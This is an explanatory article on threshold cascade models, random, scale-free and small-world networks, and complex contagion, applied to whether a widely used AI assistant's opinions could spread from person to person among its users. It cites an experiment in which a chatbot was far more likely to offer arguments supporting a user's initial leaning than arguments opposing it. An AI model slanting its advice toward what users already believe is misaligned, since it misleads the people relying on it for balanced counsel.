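# Threshold cascade models and the spread of a shared AI assistant's opinions among its users

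## Thresholds, networks and the question of a shared assistant

Threshold cascade models are mathematical models of how a behaviour or an opinion spreads among people who each wait until enough others have taken it up. Sociologists developed them for riots, strikes and the adoption of new products, and physicists and network scientists have since extended them. Their best-known result is that a slight change in conditions can determine whether a handful of early adopters converts nearly everyone or nobody else.

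The predictions of such models are less clear for a population whose members all consult the same adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026. People consult chatbots like it about money, health, law and their personal lives. Suppose that millions of people ask one such chatbot, "the assistant", about a contested matter, and that its answers lean one way. Whether the population can tip into a single opinion depends partly on how far each user follows the assistant and partly on how far users follow one another.

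### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. At that point, the person begins to think the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of zero is an instigator, who will riot even if no one else does.

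Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot then ends with one participant because nobody else would follow a single rioter.

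In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. That level is 100% in the original crowd and 1% in the altered one.

The result also holds when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city where thresholds are evenly distributed. In just over half of them, the riot stops at zero or one person because the instigator or the first follower happens to be absent.

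Nearly identical populations can thus end in opposite states, and Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals wanted from what the group did. Likewise, if the assistant's users all came to share one view, an observer could not conclude that most of them had leaned that way at first, or that the assistant's answers had been unusually persuasive.

The extreme sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the model's outcome less sensitive to such changes in the crowd, and so more predictable. In the altered crowd, for example, if either of the two people with threshold 2 joins a little early by chance, the chain resumes and all 100 riot. Real people are presumably at least this erratic, so the one-person example is best read as a limiting case.

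### From a crowd to a network

The model assumes that everyone in the square can see everyone else, which Granovetter thought was often unrealistic. In some of his simulations, friends counted for more than strangers. For most of the settings he tried, the original crowd then most often produced a single rioter. The altered crowd's outcome changed little, rarely exceeding five to ten rioters. When the outcome is fragile, the pattern of relationships can matter more than the thresholds.

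A network represents that pattern as people and the links between them. A person's contacts are the people they are linked to, and the number of contacts is the person's degree (k). The average degree across the network is z. Clustering is the share of pairs among a person's contacts who are also linked to each other. It is high in a group of close friends and usually low among the customers of one shop.

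*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) applied the threshold rule to networks. Each person observes only their k contacts and adopts the new view once at least a fraction φ of them hold it. If φ is one quarter, a person with four contacts needs one adopter among them, and a person with twelve needs three. Because the threshold is a fraction, each additional contact reduces the influence of the others. Watts began with a population in which nobody held the new view, gave it to a very small group (the seed), and let people update one at a time in random order. A global cascade occurs when the view spreads from the seed to a sizeable fraction of a very large network. Whether this can happen depends on how many people would adopt the view after just one of their contacts did, and on how those people are linked to one another.

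Watts placed links at random. *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, by Barabási and Albert, describes two other ways of building a network, each closer to real social networks in a different respect.

The small-world network of Watts and Strogatz starts from a ring of people, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Each link then has a small probability of being rewired, which moves one of its ends to a person chosen at random. Before any rewiring, half of the pairs among a person's contacts are linked to each other, but in a ring of 1,000 people news takes 250 steps to reach the far side. A few rewired links act as shortcuts that sharply reduce the number of steps between people while preserving almost all of the local clustering.

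Barabási and Albert built a scale-free network by starting with a few members and adding one newcomer at a time. Each newcomer makes a fixed number of links and favors members in proportion to the contacts they already have, so someone with twenty contacts is twice as likely to receive a new link as someone with ten. Early arrivals therefore pull further ahead. The share of members with k contacts ends up proportional to about 1/k³, a power law in which members with twice as many contacts are eight times rarer. This decline is slow compared with that in random or small-world networks, where people with very many contacts are practically absent. Barabási and Albert showed that growth alone produces no power law, and that adding links by preference among a fixed set of members eventually connects everyone to everyone. They found a similar pattern in data on 212,250 film actors, with a link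 between any two who had appeared in the same film.

### Hearing the same answer and passing it on

Users of an assistant could come to agree in two ways, and counting opinions does not distinguish them. In common exposure, people become alike because each of them heard the same source. In person-to-person spread, the only one of the two that is a cascade, some users adopt the assistant's view and their contacts adopt it from them. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which pedestrians all open their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are reacting to the rain, although they appear to be reacting to one another. Granovetter added that a threshold model is of little interest where nearly all thresholds are 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's behaviour then depends on anyone else's.

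Researchers have mistaken the influence of a shared source for contagion between peers before. In a study from the 1950s and 1960s, Coleman, Katz and Menzel tracked how 125 physicians in four small Illinois cities adopted the antibiotic tetracycline. The study became a standard demonstration that innovations spread between colleagues. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) added data on advertising. The first manufacturer had budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States within a year. When they controlled for marketing, the apparent contagion disappeared.

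The physicians' own accounts are less one-sided. Among 87 adopters, 52% named company salesmen as their first source of information about the drug and 10% named colleagues. For the final source before adoption, 5% named salesmen and 28% named colleagues. Users of an assistant could easily follow a similar pattern, first hearing an opinion from the assistant but adopting it after hearing it from a friend.

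The shape of the adoption curve doesn't establish contagion either. Contagion can produce a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off, but Van den Bulte and Lilien note that the same curve appears when people who differ in what they will pay respond independently to a steadily falling price.

Knowing who is linked to whom is often not enough to show whether people influenced each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might have jumped because Joey inspired him, because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills, or because the bridge was collapsing under both of them. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if unobserved traits shape both friendships and behaviour, observational data cannot separate influence from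 similarity without strong further assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a related problem, environmental confounding, which arises because linked people tend to be exposed to the same things. Friends who use the same assistant are a clear example, since they are both exposed to its opinions.

An intervention would show whether influence is at work. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge if Joey influences him, and would make no difference to Ian otherwise. The equivalent for an assistant would be to change its answer for a randomly chosen group of users and check whether views also change among their contacts who still receive the old answer or do not use the assistant. If the contacts' views change, the answer is spreading from person to person; if only the views of users given the new answer change, the effect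 is common exposure. The distinction also matters for correcting a mistaken answer. Under pure common exposure, a corrected answer would reach the same people by the same route, but once a mistaken answer has spread from person to person, users may continue to reinforce it among themselves, which is one form of lock-in.

The two routes can also combine. Granovetter treated outside influences as part of what sets a person's threshold. In his altered crowd, an answer that lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would bring in all 100 people, even though it would not make that person act alone.

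### Three meanings of convergence

Writers use "convergence" for at least three outcomes, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Suppose five users rate a policy from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | The five ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Shifted average | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Narrower spread | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
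| Unanimity | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |

A biased assistant could shift the average opinion and leave people as far apart as before. It could also draw people together without favouring either side. Unanimity is a much stronger outcome than either of these, and it hardly ever occurs in large populations. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) therefore treat consensus in a society as sufficient similarity, which they measure by how little opinions are dispersed. Even then, it can be unclear which of two populations is closer to consensus. They compare a population with 85% in favour and 15% against to one with 80% neutral and 10% on each side, and conclude that there is no unique answer without further criteria.

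In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from a pool of 30 tasks and stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and none discussed it with another participant. The chatbot reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. This narrowing came from common exposure to the chatbot and fell far short of unanimity. The gap is also between the averages of two groups, which can move closer together while individuals within each group continue to differ.

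*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports simulations in which an AI system transforms opinions as they pass between people. In networks taken from Twitter and Google Plus, some forms of the transformation led individuals to keep changing their minds indefinitely, even though the average opinion stabilised.

Threshold models cannot represent most of these differences. Because people in these models have only two options, the share p who hold the new view determines both the average opinion and the standard deviation, which is √(p(1−p)). A rise in p from 50% to 90% shifts the average and also reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.3. The models also cannot represent a population that drifts towards moderate views.

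### What the threshold model assumes about people

The restriction to two options is the first of several assumptions, and it suits a vote or a purchase better than an attitude held in degrees. The second is that adoption is permanent, so the number of adopters can only grow. Watts's model assumes this, and *Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of how people take up online services, does the same. But people do change their minds back, and Granovetter recognised that some people leaving could lead others to leave.

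The third assumption is that people can see what their contacts have chosen. Granovetter discussed women who adopt family planning but conceal it. Others whose thresholds have been passed do not act because they don't know about these adoptions. Opinions are often private in the same way, and conversations with an assistant are more private still. If users keep their conclusions to themselves, an opinion stops spreading between them, however persuasive the assistant's answer was.

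Threshold cascade models also require that more adopters never make a person less likely to adopt. Granovetter's exception is a restaurant, which people distrust when it is empty and find unbearable when it is full. Similarly, some people may well drop an opinion once it becomes common.

Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes a test in which Dozier (1977) estimated women's thresholds for adopting family planning from 18 Korean villages and used them to predict adoption in five others. Where the background data explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than ordinary methods. Above that level it did far better, though Granovetter cautioned that some of the background variables might have been consequences of adoption.

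For an assistant, the missing quantities call for different kinds of evidence. Experiments on individuals can measure how much weight people give its answer and whether any change in their opinions lasts. Group experiments can test whether a committed minority tips the rest. Data on social networks and usage are needed to find out how many contacts users have and whether they pass answers on. Records of deployed assistants can help test an easily missed assumption, that everyone who asks hears the same thing. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's initial leaning than when it opposed it, so two people who consulted the same assistant could get rather different advice.

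## When a small start tips a random or scale-free network

Suppose one person adopts a new view from the assistant and nobody else has heard it. Watts derived a formula for when a single adopter can set off a global cascade.

### The cascade condition

Watts considered a very large network in which links form at random and each person has only a tiny fraction of the population as contacts. Short loops are rare, so hardly anyone near the seed has two contacts who have already adopted. At first, the view can therefore spread only to people who need just one adopting contact. When the first of a person's k contacts adopts, the adopting fraction is 1/k, so the person follows if φ is at most 1/k, or equivalently if k is at most 1/φ. Watts calls such people vulnerable and everyone else stable.

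Vulnerable people also need to be in contact with one another. A vulnerable person surrounded by stable people will adopt the view but pass it to nobody. Watts argued that a global cascade requires a connected cluster of vulnerable people that contains a sizeable fraction of everyone in the network.

To find out when such a cluster exists, let p_k be the share of people who have k contacts, and let ρ_k be the probability that a person with k contacts is vulnerable. If everyone has the same threshold, ρ_k is 1 for k up to 1/φ and 0 above that. If thresholds vary, ρ_k is the share of people whose threshold is 1/k or lower. Now follow a link outwards from an adopter:

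1. The person at the other end has k contacts with probability k·p_k/z, where z is the average degree. The factor k appears because someone with ten contacts is at the end of ten links, and so is ten times as likely to be reached in this way as someone with one.
2. That person adopts with probability ρ_k.
3. The view can then continue along the person's other k − 1 links.

Multiplying these together and adding up over all values of k gives the average number of further links that each link opens. The view can keep spreading only if that number exceeds 1, which means that

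Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z.

Watts derived this inequality, his cascade condition, by calculating the average size of a cluster of vulnerable people, which becomes infinite when the two sides are equal. Porter and Gleeson (2014) reach the same inequality in *Dynamical Systems on Networks* by checking whether a tiny share of adopters grows or shrinks.

As k rises, the factor k(k − 1) in the sum grows, because people with more contacts can pass the view along more links, but ρ_k falls, because a single adopter has less influence on someone with many contacts. A small start can therefore tip the network only if the average degree is high enough for the view to have links to spread along, but low enough that enough people respond to a single adopter. This range is called the cascade window, and for some thresholds it does not exist.

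### A worked case

Watts illustrated the condition with a threshold of 0.18 for everyone. Since 1/0.18 is about 5.6, people with up to five contacts are vulnerable. If every pair of people has the same small chance of being linked, degrees follow a Poisson distribution, in which p_k = e^(−z) z^k/k! and most people have close to the average number of contacts. The condition then reduces to

z e^(−z) (1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6) > 1,

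which holds for average degrees between about 1.02 and 5.8. Solving Watts's equations for a very large population gives the following picture.

| Average degree (z) | Vulnerable people | Further links opened per link | Chance that a random single seed starts a global cascade | Share of population reached if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | over 99% | 1.03 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | 87% | 94% |
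| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | 70% | 99% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 1.03 | 11% | over 99% |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | 0% | – |

At an average degree of 6, nearly half the population would still adopt after a single contact did, but one seed cannot start a global cascade. These vulnerable people have the fewest contacts, and too few of them are linked to one another.

The chance of a cascade is higher than the vulnerable cluster's share of the population. At an average degree of 5, the cluster contains about 37% of the population, but about 70% of people can start a global cascade. The seed adopts the view by assumption, so it only needs a contact in the cluster and does not have to be vulnerable itself.

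The lower edge of the window depends mainly on how connected the network is, and little on thresholds. Below an average degree of 1, a random network consists of small fragments, so even a view that everyone would accept immediately could not travel far. Just above 1, a large connected group appears, but it is still a small part of the population. In simulations with 1,000 people at an average degree of 1.05, Watts found cascades of all sizes, distributed according to a power law. Cascades of at least 400 people were roughly half as common as cascades of at least 100.

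Near the upper edge, the network connects almost everyone, but the stability of individuals holds cascades back. Most seeds touch only stable people and convert nobody. Occasionally a seed touches the vulnerable cluster, and the whole cluster adopts. Many stable people then have two or three adopting contacts instead of one, which is enough for them to follow, and they in turn persuade others. Watts found that the cascade generally went on to reach everyone connected to the network, even if the vulnerable cluster was small. In the rows for 1.05 and 5.7, each link opens about 1.03 further links, but a successful cascade reaches 9% of people at 1.05 and nearly all of them at 5.7.

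This makes past stability a poor guide. Watts ran 1,000 trials with 1,000 people and an average degree of 6.14. In one trial the whole population converted, and the rest produced only small cascades. The seed that converted everyone would not have looked unusual beforehand. If the assistant's users were in this region, a long record of answers that spread no further than the people who asked would be weak evidence that the next answer wouldn't spread either.

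The simulated cascade at 6.14 is above the theoretical edge of 5.8 because the formula assumes an infinite network. Whitney studied how finite networks tip in this region in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*. Most stable people there need only two adopting contacts. Occasionally two vulnerable adopters share such a contact, who then adopts and carries the view into another vulnerable cluster. After enough of these steps, stable people start to convert one another. This happened about once in several hundred tries, and less often in larger networks with the same average degree. The theoretical edge is therefore probably the better guide for a population of millions.

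The "nearly total" result also applies specifically to random networks. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure*, a 2025 study of more structured networks, found that cascades from a single seed came in two distinct sizes, and that the standard calculation showed only the larger.

The window narrows quickly as the threshold rises. At φ = 0.10 it extends from an average degree of about 1 to 13.7, but at φ = 0.25 only from 1.1 to 3.9. If everyone's threshold is above 0.25, a random network of this kind has no window. This may be a serious obstacle to cascades from single seeds. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) cites a laboratory experiment by Latané and L'Herrou in which people trying to anticipate the majority choice of a 24-person group behaved in a way consistent with a threshold of one half. People may need less support than that before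 changing an opinion, but the threshold of 0.18 is illustrative rather than measured.

### Two kinds of variety

Real people differ in their thresholds and in how many contacts they have, and in Watts's results these differences have opposite effects on the cascade window. When he drew thresholds from a bell-shaped distribution, a wider spread enlarged the window. When he replaced Poisson degrees with a power law of exponent 2.5 (with very high degrees cut off), the window shrank.

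Varied thresholds help a cascade spread because they make some well-connected people vulnerable. If everyone's threshold is 0.18, nobody with ten contacts will follow a single adopter. If thresholds average 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 21% of people with ten contacts will. The same variation makes some people with five contacts stable, but each of them counts for less in the cascade condition, which gives a person with five contacts a weight of 20 (5 × 4) and a person with ten a weight of 90 (10 × 9).

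When degrees vary, many people are vulnerable to a single adopter because they have few contacts, but for the same reason they have few people to pass the view to. Suppose two networks both have an average degree of 4 and a threshold of 0.18. In the first, everyone has four contacts, and the sum in the cascade condition is 12, well above the required 4. In the second, 90% of people have two contacts and 10% have 22. The sum is only 1.8, so a single seed cannot start a global cascade even though 90% of people are vulnerable.

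However, a power law does not always reduce the risk, which also depends on how many contacts the least connected people have. In the network of Barabási and Albert, everyone has at least as many contacts as a newcomer makes on arrival. If the average is six contacts, the minimum is three, and about 71% of people have between three and five. If we treat the links as otherwise random, the sum is about 7.1, which exceeds the required 6. A Poisson network with the same average gives only 5.4. Watts's result therefore applies to the two particular families of networks he compared, and it doesn't show whether real users' networks resemble either.

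### Hubs as seeds

Even where a scale-free network resists a randomly placed seed, it can be exposed to a well-chosen one. A random seed is usually someone with few contacts, while a hub has many chances to touch the vulnerable cluster. Watts estimated the probability that a seed with k contacts triggers a global cascade as

P_k = 1 − (1 − S_v)^k,

where S_v is the share of the population in the largest vulnerable cluster. The expression in brackets is the chance that one contact lies outside the cluster, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them do.

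Watts and Dodds give degrees that can be put into this formula. They compared two networks of 10,000 people in which a person influenced three others on average. The most influential person influenced 12 others in the network where this number varied little from person to person, and 119 in the network where it varied a lot.

| Seed's contacts (k) | S_v = 1% | S_v = 4% | S_v = 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
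| 3 | 3% | 12% | 75% |
| 12 | 11% | 39% | over 99% |
| 119 | 70% | 99% | nearly 100% |

When the cluster is small, P_k is roughly k times S_v, so a hub's advantage is close to the ratio of its degree to the average degree. When the cluster is large, an ordinary person is already likely to succeed as a seed, so a hub adds little. Hubs are therefore most useful as seeds near the edges of the window. Even near the upper edge, though, they are of limited use in a Poisson network, because nobody has many times the average number of contacts.

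The percentages are somewhat too high near the upper edge because the formula treats each contact as a typical member of the population. A person's contacts tend to have more contacts than average, so they are less often vulnerable. At φ = 0.18 and an average degree of 5.7, the cluster contains about 4% of people, but the chance that a given contact belongs to it is nearer 2%. Watts reported that the formula fitted his simulations well. The error has much less effect on the comparison between hubs and ordinary people.

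### Do influential people matter?

Marketing researchers have long held that a small group of influential people shapes the opinions of everyone else. Watts and Dodds tested this idea in simulations with a threshold of 0.18, defining influentials as the most influential 10% of people.

Influentials usually started only slightly larger cascades than average people. At an average degree of 3, an influential directly influenced more than twice as many people as an average person, yet their cascades were barely larger on average. Their advantage in cascade size exceeded their advantage in direct influence only in a narrow range near the upper edge of the window. Almost anyone could start a global cascade, but only where conditions allowed one. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends much more on wind, dryness and fuel than on the spark.

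Influentials were also not prominent among the early adopters who spread the view. In dense networks, early adopters had less influence than average, because people with many contacts are hard to convert. In sparse networks, they had more influence than average, but less than the most influential 10%.

Hubs mattered more in the more unequal network. At the lower edge of the window, influentials triggered cascades over ten times as large as average people did, while directly influencing only about six times as many people. But the window was slightly narrower than in the more equal network, where even ordinary people started more successful cascades, on average, than influentials did in the unequal one.

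Much of this depends on the threshold rule. Watts and Dodds also tried an epidemic model, in which each contact with an adopter carries a separate chance of conversion. In that model, people with more contacts are easier to convert, and the upper edge of the window disappears. Influentials still had only a modest advantage as seeds. The study excluded media figures, who reach people without knowing them, so its conclusions about influentials do not carry over to the assistant itself. They apply more naturally to a well-connected user who repeats what the assistant said.

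### Larger seeds

The cascade condition assumes a seed that is tiny compared with the population, but an answer from the assistant could persuade thousands of people in scattered places during the same week.

Within the cascade window, adding seeds mostly raises the chance that at least one succeeds in starting a cascade. It hardly affects how far a successful cascade spreads, provided the seeds remain a very small share of the population. *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks*, a 2015 paper, approximates the chance that at least one of n random seeds succeeds as 1 − (1 − S_e)^n, where S_e is the share of people who belong to the vulnerable cluster or are in contact with it. With a threshold of 0.18 and an average degree of 5.75, S_e is about 3%, so one seed has about a 3% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 seeds succeeds is more than 90%.

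Outside the cascade window, a large seed can trigger a global cascade even though a single adopter cannot. In *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, Gleeson and Cahalane (2007) calculated the average cascade size for seeds that make up a given share of the population, and found that the conditions for a global cascade depend sensitively on that share. With a large seed, some people will have two or more contacts in the seed or close to it, so even stable people may adopt.

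Porter and Gleeson set out equations of this type. Let a be the share of people in the seed and q the chance that a link from someone who has not adopted leads to someone who has. The process settles where

q = a + (1 − a) Σ (k p_k/z) A_k(q).

Here A_k(q) is the chance that a person with k contacts has enough adopters among the other k − 1 to reach the threshold. If q is very small, two adopting contacts are so unlikely that only vulnerable people contribute, and the equation gives Watts's condition. As q grows, people who need two adopters begin to contribute, and later those who need three.

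A Poisson network with an average degree of 8 and a threshold of 0.18 is well outside the cascade window. Only 19% of people are vulnerable, but another 70% have between 6 and 11 contacts and adopt once two of those contacts have. Solving the equation shows that in a population of a million, 5,000 randomly chosen initial adopters (0.5%) would lead to about 15,000 in total, while 7,000 (0.7%) would lead to almost a million.

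Simulations show similarly sharp transitions. In one set of networks in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), there were 4,500 people with an average degree of 11.5, and only those with up to four contacts were vulnerable. About 215 random seeds, or 4.8% of the population, converted the entire network in perhaps 20% of trials. In general, the change from too few seeds to enough occurred within about 10% of the transitional number. *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks* (2019) uses the term "quasi-robust" for networks that withstand small seeds but not those that reach a certain size.

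The size of a cascade usually grows smoothly from zero as a sparse network becomes better connected. Gleeson and Cahalane found that for some parameter values it jumps suddenly instead, as it can in dense networks.

If thresholds follow a bell curve, some fall below zero, and people with those thresholds adopt without any encouragement. Gleeson and Cahalane call these people a natural seed, in a passage reproduced in a University of Vermont (2010) course assignment. With an average threshold of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.1, they would make up about 4% of the population. Unless the modeller cuts the distribution off at zero, they may therefore cause some of the instability seen when thresholds are widely spread.

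The seed's persuasiveness and position also matter. *Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* (2021) gives people in direct contact with the seed a separate threshold and finds that lowering it makes global cascades more likely. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) finds that choosing hubs as seeds reduces the number of seeds required, but not the number of links between communities that the view needs to pass from one to another.

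### People who need only one exposure

In the models so far, hubs have been hard to convert because they follow the same fractional rule as everyone else. In *Heterogeneous update processes shape information cascades in social networks*, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos let people follow different rules. Some, the "simple spreaders", repeatedly check a random contact and adopt the view as soon as they find one who holds it, so one adopting contact is eventually enough, however many contacts they have. The others adopt only when the fraction of adopters among their contacts exceeds a threshold. Each simulated network had 1,000 people with an average degree of 4, and most simulations began with one random seed.

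When the two types occupied random positions, adding simple spreaders enlarged cascades steadily only in networks where degrees varied widely, including scale-free ones. With a threshold of 0.25 for the others, cascades in random networks took off only once simple spreaders exceeded about 15% of the population. Watts's condition, with ρ_k set to 1 for simple spreaders of any degree, predicts a similar critical share of about 17%.

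The same condition explains why scale-free networks behave differently. A hub with 50 contacts has a weight of 2,450, which is normally left out of the sum because the hub is stable. If the hub is a simple spreader, its full weight is included. For power laws with an exponent of 3 or less, the total weight of the hubs grows without limit as the network grows, so in theory even a very small share of randomly placed simple spreaders is enough to form a connected cluster. Hubs, which protect a scale-free network under a uniform threshold, can therefore make it easier to tip when some users are simple spreaders.

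The result can reverse when threshold-based people are the ones with the most contacts. When Pinheiro and Vasconcelos placed them preferentially in the hubs, cascades in scale-free networks also needed a critical mass of simple spreaders, and this critical mass rose as degrees became more unequal. With a threshold of one half, 30% threshold-based people could be enough to impair cascades. If hubs were also linked mainly to people with few contacts, cascades rarely developed unless simple spreaders made up more than 80% of the population. Using up to 50 random seeds instead of one made cascades larger and lowered the critical mass, but did not remove it.

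Pinheiro and Vasconcelos note that applying these results would require data on how common each type is and which positions its members occupy in real networks. Both arrangements seem plausible for users of an assistant. People with large followings might repeat its answers at once because they post constantly, or they might be more careful because they have a reputation to protect.

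## Small-world networks: what shortcuts between distant groups do

Watts's cascade condition assumes that a person's contacts rarely know one another. In a small-world network many of them do, and a few shortcuts link distant groups. Those shortcuts always help a disease spread, but they can slow or stop an opinion that people adopt only after hearing it from several contacts.

### Why one long tie is not enough

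*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of spread. In a simple contagion, such as a disease or a football score, contact with one source is enough. A complex contagion requires contact with at least two different sources, so ten conversations with the same friend count as only one source. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need more than one. An action may be worthwhile only if others join in, a surprising claim is more credible when several people repeat it, an action seems legitimate when friends take part, and emotions build up in gatherings. Credibility and legitimacy seem the most relevant to opinions.

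Suppose that 1,000 people form a ring, and that each person knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts a new view once two of these contacts have. If two people next to each other start with the view, the next person on each side knows both of them and adopts it. The person after that then has two adopting contacts and adopts it too. The view advances one place in each direction per step and covers the ring in 499 steps, about twice as many as news or a disease would need.

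A long tie links two people with no contacts in common. If one connects an adopter to someone on the far side, a disease would start spreading there too, but the opinion would not, because that person has only one adopting contact. A second long tie to the same person, from another adopter, would convert them, but each of their neighbours would still have only one adopting contact. The opinion would start spreading on the far side only if a third tie reached one of those neighbours.

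Centola and Macy therefore measure the width of a bridge as well as its length. A person's neighbourhood is that person plus their contacts. When two neighbourhoods overlap, the width of the bridge from the first to the second is the number of ties between the members they share and the members who belong only to the second. If we number the people around the ring, person 3's neighbourhood is 1 to 5 and person 6's is 4 to 8. They share 4 and 5, and the ties 4–6, 5–6 and 5–7 give the bridge a width of three. Once 1 to 5 have adopted, 4 and 5 convert 6, and then 5 and 6 convert 7.

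On a ring where everyone has *z* contacts, the widest bridge has *z*(*z* + 2)/8 ties. A view that requires *a* adopting contacts needs a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties. If everyone has four contacts and the view requires two of them to adopt it, both numbers are three, so the widest bridge is just wide enough. *Complex contagions* (2022) uses the need for wide bridges to explain why innovations from farming equipment to Twitter memberships have often spread geographically. People who live near one another tend to have overlapping circles of friends.

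### How rewiring can stop a spread

Rewiring creates a long tie by moving a local one. Suppose the tie between 5 and 6 in the ring moves elsewhere. Person 6 now has only one contact among the first five people (person 4), and so does person 7 (person 5), so the view stops there. It can still arrive from the other direction, but a second gap can keep it from reaching everyone in between. A disease would pass the gap easily and gain a shortcut. Three randomly moved ties are almost certain to block the opinion's path around the ring and very unlikely to form a new bridge across it.

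When people have more contacts, the network can lose some ties and still spread the view. If everyone on the ring has ten contacts and still needs only two adopters among them, the widest bridge has 15 ties, and three of them are enough to spread the view. Some rewiring can then help it spread, because rewiring creates new bridges without destroying the old ones.

Centola and Macy found both effects in simulations of 40,000 people on a grid, where each person had eight contacts and adopted a view once two of them had. Moving very few ties made no difference. Moving more first sped up the spread and then slowed it, and once about 10% of ties had moved, the view stopped spreading. The change was abrupt, and in every run the view reached either at least 99% of people or less than 1%. When people needed three adopters, the spread failed once about 3% of ties had moved. In a clustered scale-free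 network where everyone needed two, moving 0.1% of ties prevented almost all cascades, because most people had few contacts and the bridges between them had few spare ties.

Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. The closest study examined who joined communities on the blogging site LiveJournal. People were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with each other. This fits the theory, but people in tight circles may also join the same communities because they share interests.

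### When people sometimes adopt early

All of this assumes that nobody adopts below their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that if people occasionally do, shortcuts between distant groups can speed up the spread instead of slowing it.

They compare two networks of n people. The first is the ring, in which each person has four contacts. The second keeps the ties between immediate neighbours but replaces those between next-nearest neighbours with random ties, so the average is still four contacts. A person with two adopting contacts always adopts, while a person with only one adopts with a small probability q in each round. If q were zero, a view that started with two neighbours would not spread to everyone in the second network.

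With q above zero, the spread in the second network has two stages. First, early adoptions slowly extend an unbroken run of adopters along the ring. Each adopter in the run has about two long ties, and eventually two of these ties lead to the same distant person, who adopts because two contacts have. The number of pairs of long ties grows with the square of the run's length, just as the number of pairs of people who could share a birthday grows with the square of a group's size, which is why even a small group is likely to include a match. A run of about √n people is therefore enough, or about a thousand people in a population of a million.

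Such a run takes about √n/q rounds to grow, and Eckles and colleagues prove that the view then covers the whole network within roughly the same time, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with n. On the original ring, the spread takes at least n/4 rounds however large q is. In large populations, the view therefore spreads faster on the network with long ties if q is well above 1/√n. If people need θ adopting contacts instead of two, the same holds if q is well above n^(−1/θ), again ignoring a slowly growing factor. For a million people, n^(−1/θ) is 0.001 when they need two adopters, 0.01 when they need three and about 0.03 when they need four.

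These conditions apply to very large networks, and those for smaller networks may be less strict. In a 2019 draft, Eckles and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and found that long ties sped up the spread once q exceeded 0.0074.

If early adoption happens only between immediate neighbours on the ring, replacing far fewer than √n local ties with long ones still slows the spread, because it opens gaps in the ring without creating usable bridges. This slowdown disappeared in simulations that allowed early adoption along every tie.

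Field studies cited by Eckles and colleagues suggest that such early adoptions are common enough in practice. In these studies, many people adopted after a single contact had done so, and each additional adopter raised the adoption rate less than fivefold. Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook friendships at American colleges. With q at 0.05, a second adopter raised the probability of adoption twentyfold, so the simulated people depended on reinforcement more than the people in the field studies did. Even so, randomly rewiring 10% of ties shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. Spread was also faster after adding random ties than after adding ties between people who already had a contact in common. The effects were in the same direction with q at 0.001.

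The proof by Eckles and colleagues requires adoption to be hard to reverse. It allows reversals only if their probability per round is far below 1/√n. Centola and Macy had also tried random variation in people's decisions, and rewiring still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. But people in their version reconsidered at every step regardless of their earlier choices, so early adopters were likely to drop the view soon afterwards. Such rare reversal as the proof requires is plausible for an expensive purchase. But someone who picks up an opinion from one friend may well abandon it when nobody else agrees, and in that case Centola and Macy's result is probably the better guide.

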